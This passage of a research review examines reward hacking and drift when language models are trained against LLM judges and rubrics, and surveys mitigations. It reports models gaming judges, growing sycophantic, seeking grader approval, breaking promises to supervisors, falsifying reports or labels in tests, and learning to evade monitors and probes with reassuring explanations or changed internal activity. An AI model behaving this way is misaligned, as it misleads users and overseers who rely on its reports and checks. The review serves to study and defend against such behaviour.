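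CHERRL also lets researchers test whether an outside observer could notice hacking. The researchers built a detection agent, a language model that can search the training logs and run calculations on them. It has access to the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean score or the planted preference. The agent compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut the policy may have learned, counts how often that shortcut appears, and narrows down when it began to spread.

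The best version found the start of hacking in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the format run, where hacking emerged so gradually that its starting point is unclear. A simpler monitor that examined each step separately missed three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the result doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted bias, whereas an ordinary judge has many, which may reinforce or hide one another.

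### Judges of work without an answer key

Similar problems arise when nobody has planted a bias. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes training agents that read long documents in parts and take notes. In early experiments, the agents frequently reward-hacked the judge, Qwen3-14B. The developers now screen every answer for hedging, ambiguity, special tokens and excessive length before the judge grades it, and an answer that fails receives no reward. A vague answer about a document can seem to cover several possibilities at once, but hedging rarely helps in mathematics, where a solution ends in one result.

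The developers evaluate the finished agent with a different judge, Qwen3-235B, so that tricks the agent learned for fooling the first judge don't inflate the results. Zhou's experiments suggest that this precaution may not be enough, since a larger model accepted 77% of the wrong answers that a smaller model from the same family had helped to produce.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton likewise suggest using a stronger judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth on fuzzy tasks. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three leading models this way for rubrics. The gap formula still works, but it then measures the disagreement between two fallible scorers. Suppose the training judge accepts 90 of 100 pieces of advice, the stronger judge accepts 70, and careful experts would accept 40. The measured gap is 20 points, but the true gap is 50. Kenton and colleagues warn that when no objective answer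 exists, it may be much harder for a judge to tell persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones.

Developers could also adapt Lyu and colleagues' exposure calculation, for example by counting how often the starting policy flatters the user and adding flattery to mediocre answers to see how much it raises the judge's score. Lyu and colleagues' experiments used integer answers and a judge that only accepted or rejected them, so they did not test whether this would predict what a policy learns on open-ended questions. The method also finds only flaws that somebody has thought to look for. An audit for the 14 known flaws would have missed the fluent solutions with one wrong sum that fooled Zhou and Wang's judges.

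## What changes over repeated rounds

A fixed scorer has the same flaws at the end of training as at the start. In a typical case from Anthropic, Rosu and Wang (2026, *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden misbehaviour. They first tried two rewards that scored one investigation at a time, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it had not established. Rosu and Wang noticed this and switched to a reward that compares two investigations, which was harder to exploit.

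In self-rewarding, each update changes the policy, the judge and the answers used in the next round of training, so the flaws can also change between rounds. Drift is gradual, unintended change of this kind, and it can continue even if no single round produces an alarming change.

### A taste for confidence over three rounds

Suppose the policy answers the question about gymnastics confidently half the time ("Join a beginners' class this week") and cautiously the other half ("A class may suit you if your knees are sound"). The two kinds of answer are equally good on average, but the judge gives confident ones an extra 0.4 points. Let $z_t$ be the log-odds of a confident answer after round $t$ and $b_t$ the judge's extra credit for confidence. If each round's KL penalty is tied to the latest policy, a fully converged update gives

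$$z_{t+1}=z_t+\frac{b_t}{\beta},\qquad b_{t+1}=b_t+\lambda\,(z_{t+1}-z_t)$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how much a change in the policy's writing carries over to its judging. The table uses $\beta=1$ and compares a fixed judge, which has $\lambda=0$, with one that shares the policy's weights and has $\lambda=0.5$.

| After round | Confident answers, fixed judge (%) | Confident answers, shared weights (%) | Extra credit, shared weights |
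|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 69 | 73 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 77 | 87 | 1.35 |

Both policies become more confident, but only the shared judge gets worse. Suppose the man mentions an old injury, which makes the cautious answer better by one point. The fixed judge still ranks the cautious answer first, because 1 is more than 0.4. After three rounds, the shared judge ranks the confident answer first, which it would not have done at the start.

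The training data changes too. At the start, 6% of groups of four answers contain no cautious answer. After three rounds with shared weights, 57% contain none, and the policy cannot learn from comparisons within those groups that caution is sometimes right.

The value of $\lambda$ here is invented, and it need not be positive. In the original self-rewarding experiment, the judge's agreement with people rose slightly over two rounds. If better writing makes a model a better judge, $\lambda$ is negative and the bias shrinks.

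A habit can also grow when the scorer gives it no extra reward. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers two ways of completing a task that earn the same reward, such as completing it while feeling happy or while feeling distressed. In its simulations, training can exaggerate whichever tendency the model had at first. For example, suppose a policy succeeds in style A 30% of the time, succeeds in style B 10% of the time and otherwise fails. In a simple policy-gradient model, the push on each option is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.4, so A gets a push of 0.18 and B only 0.06, and the gap between them widens.

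### Changed answers or a changed judge

A rising score from a self-judging model can come from the answers or from the judge. To separate them, a developer can keep the old judge and have it score the new answers. Let $s_{jk}$ be the average score that the judge from round $j$ gives to the answers from round $k$. Then

$$s_{11}-s_{00}=(s_{01}-s_{00})+(s_{11}-s_{01})$$

The first bracket is the change in the old judge's scores from the old answers to the new ones, and the second is the difference between the two judges' scores on the same answers. If the old judge gives the old answers 4.0 and the new ones 4.2, and the new judge gives the new ones 4.6, then two-thirds of the 0.6 rise is leniency. The remaining 0.2 may still be reward hacking, since the old judge also has flaws.

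Two experiments already described give opposite results on whether it is mainly the judge's standards or the answers that change. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the judge became more lenient towards an unchanged set of answers, so only its standards had changed. In Zhou's experiment with school mathematics, a frozen copy of the original judge also accepted the later wrong answers more often, so most of the change was in the answers. One likely reason for the difference is that Meta-Rewarding trained the judge directly on its own verdicts, while Zhou trained the model only on answers. A judge's standards can therefore change when it shares weights with the model being trained, but two rounds of training on answers may not change them much.

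### Models that favour their own text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others. A judge may also pick its own answers often because they are better, so researchers compare its choices with people's choices on the same pairs. If a judge picks its own answer in 70 of 100 pairs and people pick that answer in 60, the judge's rate is 10 percentage points higher than theirs.

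Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared models' judgements of their own answers with people's judgements in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, the judges also favoured some other models, and the researchers concluded that they had too little data to establish a bias. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) give stronger evidence of such a bias in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They fine-tuned models to recognise their own summaries, and the better a model became at this, the more it preferred its own summaries.

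Both studies compare texts by different writers. In self-rewarding, the policy writes all the candidates, so self-preference cannot favour one author over another. It can still favour the candidates most typical of the policy. If it does, the effect would resemble sharpening, and the policy's usual style would become more common each round.

### Loss of variety

One way to measure variety is to sort answers by meaning and calculate an effective number of answers, $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the shares. If half the replies about gymnastics recommend a class, 30% a medical check and 20% another sport, the effective number is 2.8. If training changes the shares to 90%, 7% and 3%, the effective number falls to 1.5. Average quality might be the same or higher, so an ordinary benchmark might not show the change.

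Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that training against a learned reward model made answers to the same question much less varied than imitation alone did. They studied a single stage of training, but Song and colleagues also saw variety fall during repeated self-improvement on problems with an answer key. Training on majority votes pushes the model towards a single answer.

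Some loss of variety is the purpose of training when a question has one right answer, but in advice, that loss removes good alternatives. It also slows improvement in later rounds, because the policy cannot learn from excellent answers it no longer writes.

### Model collapse and filtered data

Variety also disappears when a model trains on its own text without any scorer. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on text generated by the one before it. Rare material disappeared first, and later models produced repetitive nonsense.

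Sampling error explains the early losses. If a turn of phrase has a 1% chance of appearing in each text and the model writes 100 texts, there is a 37% chance that none contains it and the next model has no example to learn from. Errors in fitting the data add up in a similar way. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data in every generation, the damage was much smaller.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object that developers rarely throw away their old data. They compared replacing the data each round with adding the new text to everything before it. For linear regression, they show that the error after $n$ rounds grows in proportion to $n$ when new data replaces old. When the data accumulates, the error never exceeds

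$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{i^2}=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64$$

times its first-round value. Their experiments with language and image models showed the same contrast.

Yuan and colleagues' version of self-rewarding is closer to replacement, because each round's preference pairs come from the latest policy. But neither result on model collapse covers data that a scorer has filtered. Filtering with an answer key removes wrong answers before they can build up, although rare correct solutions can still disappear. A biased judge pushes every round in the same direction, and keeping the original data protects less against this than against random error.

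Suppose a fixed judge's selection multiplies the odds of a confident answer by 1.5 each round, and the next model imitates the selected answers exactly. If the training set includes none of the original answers, the share of confident answers climbs from 50% towards 100%. If the original answers always make up a fifth of the training set, the share settles at about 76%. If the developer instead adds each round's selection to a growing pool, the original answers become an ever smaller part of it, and the share of confident answers keeps climbing towards 100%, but more and more slowly. Accumulating answers this way prevents the collapse that Shumailov and colleagues describe, but only slows this kind of drift.

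A filter can also miss a trait altogether. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that Google's Gemini picks up by imitating a teacher model's answers, including confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with a different teacher's removed both traits, but dropping the prompts did not. In self-training, the teacher is the previous version of the policy. A helpfulness score could let such traits through in every round, though Engels and Nanda did not study repeated rounds.

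### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change in reward signals made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic in an update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

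The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that these ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse in some cases. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

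Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model. The user trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because its metrics included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in the reward. Users who liked agreement in the training data would probably like it in the trial too.

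People supplied the new signal in this episode, so the model was not rewarding itself, and the episode concerned only one update to a model that had already had several. It is better evidence that a modest change in the mix of rewards can shift behaviour than that small biases compound. OpenAI also did not publish a test that removed one change at a time, so we have only the company's judgment of what the ratings contributed. Still, there is a longer loop, because users react to one version and their reactions help to train the next.

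### Whether training changes what a model aims at

All these changes could be habits of style or judgment. More seriously, a model could learn to pursue the score itself, or start behaving badly in settings unrelated to the training. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the second possibility in November 2025. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues cite that study in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. They interpret this as the model learning to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task.

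The hacking in the Anthropic study involved programming tasks, where tests supply the reward. Flawed tests and flawed judges both reward bad work, so the result could carry over to training with a judge. But giving slightly overconfident advice is less clearly cheating than writing a program that tricks its tests. If the wider misbehaviour depends on the model learning that it is a system that cheats, learning to flatter a judge may cause less of it.

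Good behaviour can also spread beyond the training scenarios. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) replicated an OpenAI result by training GPT-OSS-20B on scenarios that target traits such as truthfulness. The model improved in subjects outside its training and on separate alignment tests, but other models improved much less.

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied whether training makes models pursue the score. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This is hard to observe, because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Stating in the prompt what the grader rewards doesn't solve this, since a capable model may recognise that it is being tested.

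The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy of the model read documents in which the grader preferred one style of code, such as compact list comprehensions, and users or OpenAI's leadership preferred another, such as explicit loops. A second copy read the reverse. For each belief the researchers used about 4,600 documents, which described what each party rewards and never how a model behaves. The measure is

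$$\text{gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

where $R$ is the share of answers that use feature $f$, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the opposing party. The subscripts show which option each one prefers. If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour.

The method needs two parties with opposed preferences. In an earlier version, the documents described only one. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and complied. When the two parties' preferences were opposed, the method correctly identified which party each of three test models had learned to please, at least on short Python tasks.

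Højmark and colleagues then applied it to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, although the trend varied between evaluations. Gaps between pairs of other parties stayed comparatively flat.

In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

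| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards completing the task (%) | Believes grader rewards honesty (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The late version's honesty depended on whether it thought the grader wanted honesty. The documents did not make it less honest, since its 87% is close to its rate before it read any. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, reports the same pattern in a test where the model chose whether to falsify regulatory reports. The definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect another goal, so the results don't show which kind o3 resembles.

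These results also need replication on other models. In a 2026 blog post, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji compared the open model Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. vigji also describes the o3 training as RLVR, and the invented documents concern a grader of that kind, so neither study shows what happens when a judge scores advice. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, and suggest that a chat model trained on human preferences may be most aware of what is rewarded in conversation.

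There is a general argument that covers both kinds of reward. If an update changes how often each answer appears, a trait becomes more common when answers with the trait gain more than answers without it:

$$\Delta p=p\,(1-p)\,(w_T-w_N)$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers that have the trait. On average, the update multiplies the probability of an answer with the trait by $w_T$ and the probability of an answer without it by $w_N$. If 10% of answers try to guess what the grader will reward, and the factors are 1.18 and 0.98, one update raises that share to 11.8%. The formula is the same whether a program or a judge supplied the score.

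Variety in the training tasks may favour guessing what the grader wants. Training reinforces a trick that works in one of 100 environments only in that environment, but it can reinforce guessing the grader's wishes in all of them. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, formalises such arguments in a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training methods. The framework explains why a trait spreads once it exists and earns reward. To use it for open-ended questions, a developer would still have to measure how strongly a particular judge rewards the trait.

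Seeking a grader's approval is also different from plotting towards a lasting goal. Bronson Schoen, one of Højmark's co-authors, thinks current models mostly seek approval, according to *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, The Cognitive Revolution's summary of an interview with him. He adds that a model with a long-term goal could look the same from outside. It is hard to separate these cases by testing finished models. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of test runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra's output included a remark that it might be in a test, and Apollo had only three days with the model. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

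## Ways to limit reward hacking and drift

Tests of a finished model may not reveal what it learned in training, so developers also try to prevent problems earlier. They can fix the rubric before training, change how the reward is computed, or monitor the run and intervene.

### Testing and repairing rubrics before training

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests model-written rubrics on 169 questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer. One question asks for the probability, as a single percentage without hedging, that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no prevention trials and give no such figure, so an honest answer has to explain why they don't support one. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials proved that the drug never works. Under that rubric, an answer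 of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

For each question, one model writes a rubric from the question and the evidence. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score well, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scores that answer and an honest one. Opus 5 then checks the designed answer against a list of permitted and prohibited claims, which the rubric writer never sees. The rubric fails if the designed answer breaks the list's rules but scores at least as high as the honest one.

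On 150 of the questions, the failure rate of rubrics written by 11 models ranged from 8% for Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 hard questions, chosen because at least two of three reference models had failed on them, it ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the list of permitted claims never failed on those 45, so good rubrics for them are possible. Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate on the hard questions from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5.

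The failure rates depend heavily on which model does the final check. With the same rubrics, answers and scores, the rate was 33% when Opus 5 checked the answers, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The test is therefore better at finding individual faulty rubrics than at measuring how common they are. It also looks for only one kind of fault, credit for unsupported claims.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both attacks and repairs rubrics. A model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If a verifier gives the answer full marks and a separate quality judge confirms the defect, a repair agent revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the valid criteria intact. For example, a rubric that asks only for the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that names Paris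 but places it in Asia. The repair adds a check on the location. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

Averaged over nine test sets, the repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. The gain depended on the attacker writing deliberately flawed answers. Accuracy was only 71.7% when it described possible defects without writing answers, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate defects. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the repairs gave the policy few extra items to score points on.

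Yang and colleagues then trained three policies on 2,000 user requests. Qwen2.5-3B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.6% to 18.2% with unrepaired rubrics and to 24.3% with repaired ones. Repair added little for the stronger Qwen3-4B, whose rate rose from 40.0% to 41.7% with unrepaired rubrics and to 42.4% with repaired ones. Yang and colleagues call these length-controlled gains indirect evidence of less reward hacking. They also warn that the quality judge's errors can enter the rubric. One model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, played every role except the verifier, so a defect it cannot recognise will survive every round. Lyu and colleagues' exposure calculation could help decide which known flaws to repair first.

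### Making the same judge harder to exploit

The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point, whether the move is a genuine improvement or an exploit of the reward. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that scores 0.5 more than the other answers. If training reaches the exact solution of the objective, the trick's share rises to 13% when $\beta=0.1$ and to 96% when $\beta=0.05$. A genuine improvement that is equally rare and scores equally well spreads just as much.

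Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. The penalty also failed to prevent hacking in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). Every run used a KL penalty, but in all ten runs on hard coding problems without other safeguards, the model learned to bypass the tests that scored it.

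An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results. If three models score a flawed answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, using the lowest score removes most of the reward the other two would have given it. This works only if at least one model gives the flawed answer a low score. Eisenstein and colleagues, cited in *Rubric Dropout*, conclude in the title of their 2024 paper that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Zhou's three-judge reward failed because the judges shared the same weaknesses.

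Rubric Dropout changes the target instead of adding judges. At each training step, a program randomly leaves out some of a question's criteria, using the same selection for every answer in the group so that their scores remain comparable. Suppose two answers are each 4 points ahead of their group, one because of a single criterion worth 4 points and the other because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If the program drops each criterion with a probability of one half, both answers are still 2 points ahead on average. But the first loses its whole lead in half the steps, and the second in only one step in 16. In general, with $f$ as the share dropped, the variance of an answer's lead is

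$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ is the answer's mark on it minus the group's average mark. Rewards that depend on one heavy criterion therefore become noisy, which may slow the spread of a trick that satisfies only that criterion. The researchers offer this as intuition rather than an established mechanism.

They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for reference scores on medical and science questions unlike those in training. The table shows Claude's scores as percentages. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

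| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did little to raise the peak. With half the criteria dropped, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini accepted 37% of the criteria against Claude's verdict, down from 40%. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer.

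Many rubrics state the same requirement more than once. If three criteria repeat it, dropping each criterion independently with probability one half removes all three only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, which raised the late score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain is doubtful because the researchers ran that comparison twice, and ordinary dropout did better in the other pair of runs, by 26.2% to 25.1%. Most of the other results come from single runs.

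### Judges that report calibrated confidence

A judge's confidence is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives an 80% chance of being right, about 80% are right. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) use such probabilities as rewards. Their judge, a 26-billion-parameter model from their company FuturixAI, estimates the probability $p$ that a final answer is correct, without seeing the answer key. A program averages the estimate over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then adjusts it:

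$$r=\sigma\big(a\,\mathrm{logit}(p)+b\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{logit}(p)$ is the log-odds $\log(p/(1-p))$. The researchers fitted $a$ and $b$ on 1,024 answers from other models, each known to be right or wrong. With $a=1$ and $b=-1$, for instance, an estimate of 80% becomes a reward of about 0.6.

After 100 updates with this reward, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% after training with the answer key and 72.8% with random rewards. The model showed no sign of hacking the judge, although 100 updates is a short run. Training with a conventional judge built on the same base model raised accuracy to 75.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated both judges in the same way, so the comparison tests how the judges produce probabilities and can't show whether calibration helps.

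When $a$ is positive, the adjustment also never changes which of two answers scores higher, so it can correct how strongly an update favours an answer but not a judge that scores the wrong answer higher. Calibration does not carry over to all questions either. In a run on hard problems, the judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being right, but only 17% were. On coding problems, only 74% of the answers it rated above 90% were right. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers of the new kind. For questions that ask for advice, someone would first have to decide which answers count as right.

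### Updating the judge with the policy

A fixed rubric becomes less useful when most of the policy's answers satisfy it. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) trains a model to write new criteria for each group of answers after reading them, while a separate frozen model marks the criteria as met or not. Training alternates between the rubric writer and the policy. One part of the writer's reward is

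$$R=\frac{\sum_m w_m\,\bar v_m(1-\bar v_m)}{\sum_m w_m}$$

where $w_m$ is the weight of criterion $m$ and $\bar v_m$ is the share of answers that meet it. A criterion that half the answers meet contributes 0.25 before weighting, and one that they all meet contributes nothing.

This reward favours criteria that separate the answers, whether or not they separate them by quality. "Mentions a doctor" and "does not mention a doctor" would get the same reward. The method therefore also uses anchor answers with a known ranking. The writer does not see these answers, but its reward is higher when its criteria rank them correctly.

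The paper reports that this trained an 8-billion-parameter policy better than a 70-billion-parameter reward model did. Tencent's WeChat Search now uses a model trained this way for all its AI answers, after live comparisons in which searches, time spent and positive user actions all increased. These results come from real use, but they have the same weakness as the user ratings behind GPT-4o's sycophancy, because people may also return to a service that tells them what they want to hear.

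*EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the rubric writer and the policy against each other at every step, without outside supervision. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other can settle on shared shortcuts. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes scoring a fixed set of reference answers throughout training to detect changes in the evaluator's standard. A change in these scores shows that the standard has changed, but not whether it has improved.

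*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests each change to the reward before adopting it. Every five updates, a model examines recent answers and their scores, diagnoses a fault and proposes several revisions. A program then scores the same answers with the old reward and each revision. It adopts a revision only if the revision corrects the faulty scores, leaves sound ones alone and still distinguishes between the answers in a group. A revision can also change how the scores are combined. For example, an answer with invented statistics might still score well if one criterion about evidence were added, but a separate penalty would lower its score more. The method did better than fixed rubrics on writing and role-play under three different judges. But language models still judge which scores are faulty, so any fault they all miss will remain.

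### Adding checks that a program can make

Some open-ended tasks have parts that a program can verify. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how a computer environment, such as a terminal or a website, will respond to an action. A judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and the reward is the average rating multiplied by 5. For some examples, a program also checks the prediction and scores it 0 or 25. The developers combine judge and program in a ratio of 9 to 1.

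The policy learned to praise itself in the predictions, with phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". To counter this, the developers relied on the program's checks, told the judge to require exact matches wherever only one output was possible, and gave it only the prediction, without the policy's reasoning.

If rule-based checks supply only a small share of the reward, they may not offset what a model gains by tricking the judge. If the 9-to-1 ratio applies to two scores for the same prediction, raising the judge's average rating by one point gains 4.5 points of reward, while failing the program's check loses only 2.5. A stricter design is to have the checks override the judge's score, as Jin and colleagues did for web applications.

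Wahi (2026), in *LLM-AS-A-JUDGE IS NOT AN ORACLE*, recommends the same rule after months of running systems that automatically rewrite prompts rather than train weights. But fixed checks can have loopholes too. In one of Wahi's early systems, an optimiser meant to improve a code-quality judge's instructions replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5. This happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92.

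### Stopping early and checking by hand

In the Rubric Dropout experiments, stopping training at the right time would have helped more than dropout. Without dropout, the policy peaked at 31.2% in medicine and 67.5% in science, higher than any run with dropout scored late in training. To find those peaks, the researchers had Claude grade a test set every 20 steps, at about 20 times the training judge's price per token. For rubric-based training, the self-internalization gap is a cheaper signal of when to stop, though it cannot detect a bad rubric.

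Using the reference measure to choose a stopping point also makes it less reliable as a final test. A run of 600 steps with a check every 20 steps produces 30 versions to choose from. If all 30 were equally good and the measurement errors were independent, the highest-scoring version would still score about two standard errors above average. Developers therefore need fresh questions for the final test. Wahi's systems raise a warning when the score on training cases rises but the score on held-out cases does not. They also include "canary" cases that can't be passed without cheating, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating.

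People can notice faults that no test covers, but they can read only a small sample. If 3% of answers contain a new trick, a random sample of 20 has a 46% chance of including one, and a sample of 100 has a 95% chance. In Goel and colleagues' study, each expert comparison of two research plans took 45 minutes on average, so comparing 100 pairs would take about 75 hours. Reading the highest-scoring answers first should reveal tricks sooner, because training reinforces those answers. Reading helps only if the reader recognises the problem and the developers act on it. OpenAI did not act on testers' doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o.

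### Monitors that flag suspect answers

A monitor can examine far more answers than people can. CHERRL's detection agent only observes a run, whereas Wong and colleagues studied monitors that intervene in training. They trained Qwen3-4B on coding, medical advice and biography writing, using three tasks with known loopholes. The monitor was either a language model that judged the answers or a probe, a small classifier that takes the policy's internal activations as input.

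When a flag led to a penalty, the monitor's verdict became part of the reward, so the policy learned to avoid being flagged as well as to do the task. Most coding runs still ended in hacking. Hacks that the judge missed were more likely to come with reassuring explanations, which became more common during training. When the monitor was a probe, the policy's internal activity changed so that the probe detected fewer hacks. In three runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used as the monitor and by 30% to 34% for three other judges that were not used in training.

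For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors by reversing some of the correct labels at random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy prevented hacking at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. A policy cannot learn to exploit random errors because nothing about an answer predicts them. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will prevent hacking during training.

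The result also depends on how training treats flagged answers. A weak penalty did not stop the hacking. A strong one stopped more of it but led to more evasion, and with the strongest graded penalty, 40% of the probe runs ended up producing almost only wrong answers. Dropping flagged answers from the update instead removes their direct effect on the policy. With the probe, this prevented the change in the policy's internal activity, but the hacks that the probe missed still earned their full reward, so the policy learned them in some runs. Dropping answers gave no benefit when the monitor was a judge.

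The most relevant test for open-ended questions is the medical one, where answers earned half marks for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. Wong and colleagues made the monitors flag more answers, replaced some hard questions with easier ones, used a stronger judge, and dropped the answers flagged by the probe instead of penalising them. These changes reduced sycophancy by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level seen in training without the loophole, and hardly affected accuracy. In the biography task, a similar redesign sharply reduced invented facts when the monitor was a judge, but had little effect when it was a probe. Each task had one loophole that the researchers already understood, while a real training run may have many unidentified ones.

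### New information or a sturdier judge

These remedies differ in whether they supply information that the judge lacked.

| Remedy | What it adds to the judge |
|---|---|
| KL penalty, Rubric Dropout | Nothing |
| Ensembles | Whatever one member notices and the others miss |
| Adversarial repair of rubrics | Knowledge that the model had but did not put into the rubric |
| Calibration | How often the judge is right at each level of confidence |
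| Rubrics updated with anchor answers | A known ranking of some answers |
| Rule-based checks | Facts that a program can verify |
| A stronger judge or people | Better judgments of a sample of answers |
| Monitors | Evidence of a suspected kind of hacking |

The KL penalty and Rubric Dropout can limit the damage from a long training run, but they add no new information. If the judge can't tell good advice from merely confident advice, the policy won't learn the difference from either of them. Adversarial repair and having the judge commit to its own answer first can do more, because both draw out knowledge the model would otherwise leave unused, but they can't help beyond what the model already knows.

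New information can raise the limit, but on open-ended questions it is scarce and usually covers only part of what makes an answer good. Developers also have to choose whether to use it in the reward or hold it out as a check. Using it in the reward can improve every update, but the policy may learn to exploit its gaps, as Wong and colleagues' policies did with the monitors. The policy can't learn directly from information that is held out, but that information remains a more independent check. Developers who can get only a few hundred expert judgments therefore have good reason to keep some of them out of training.

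## How this compares with training on mathematics and code

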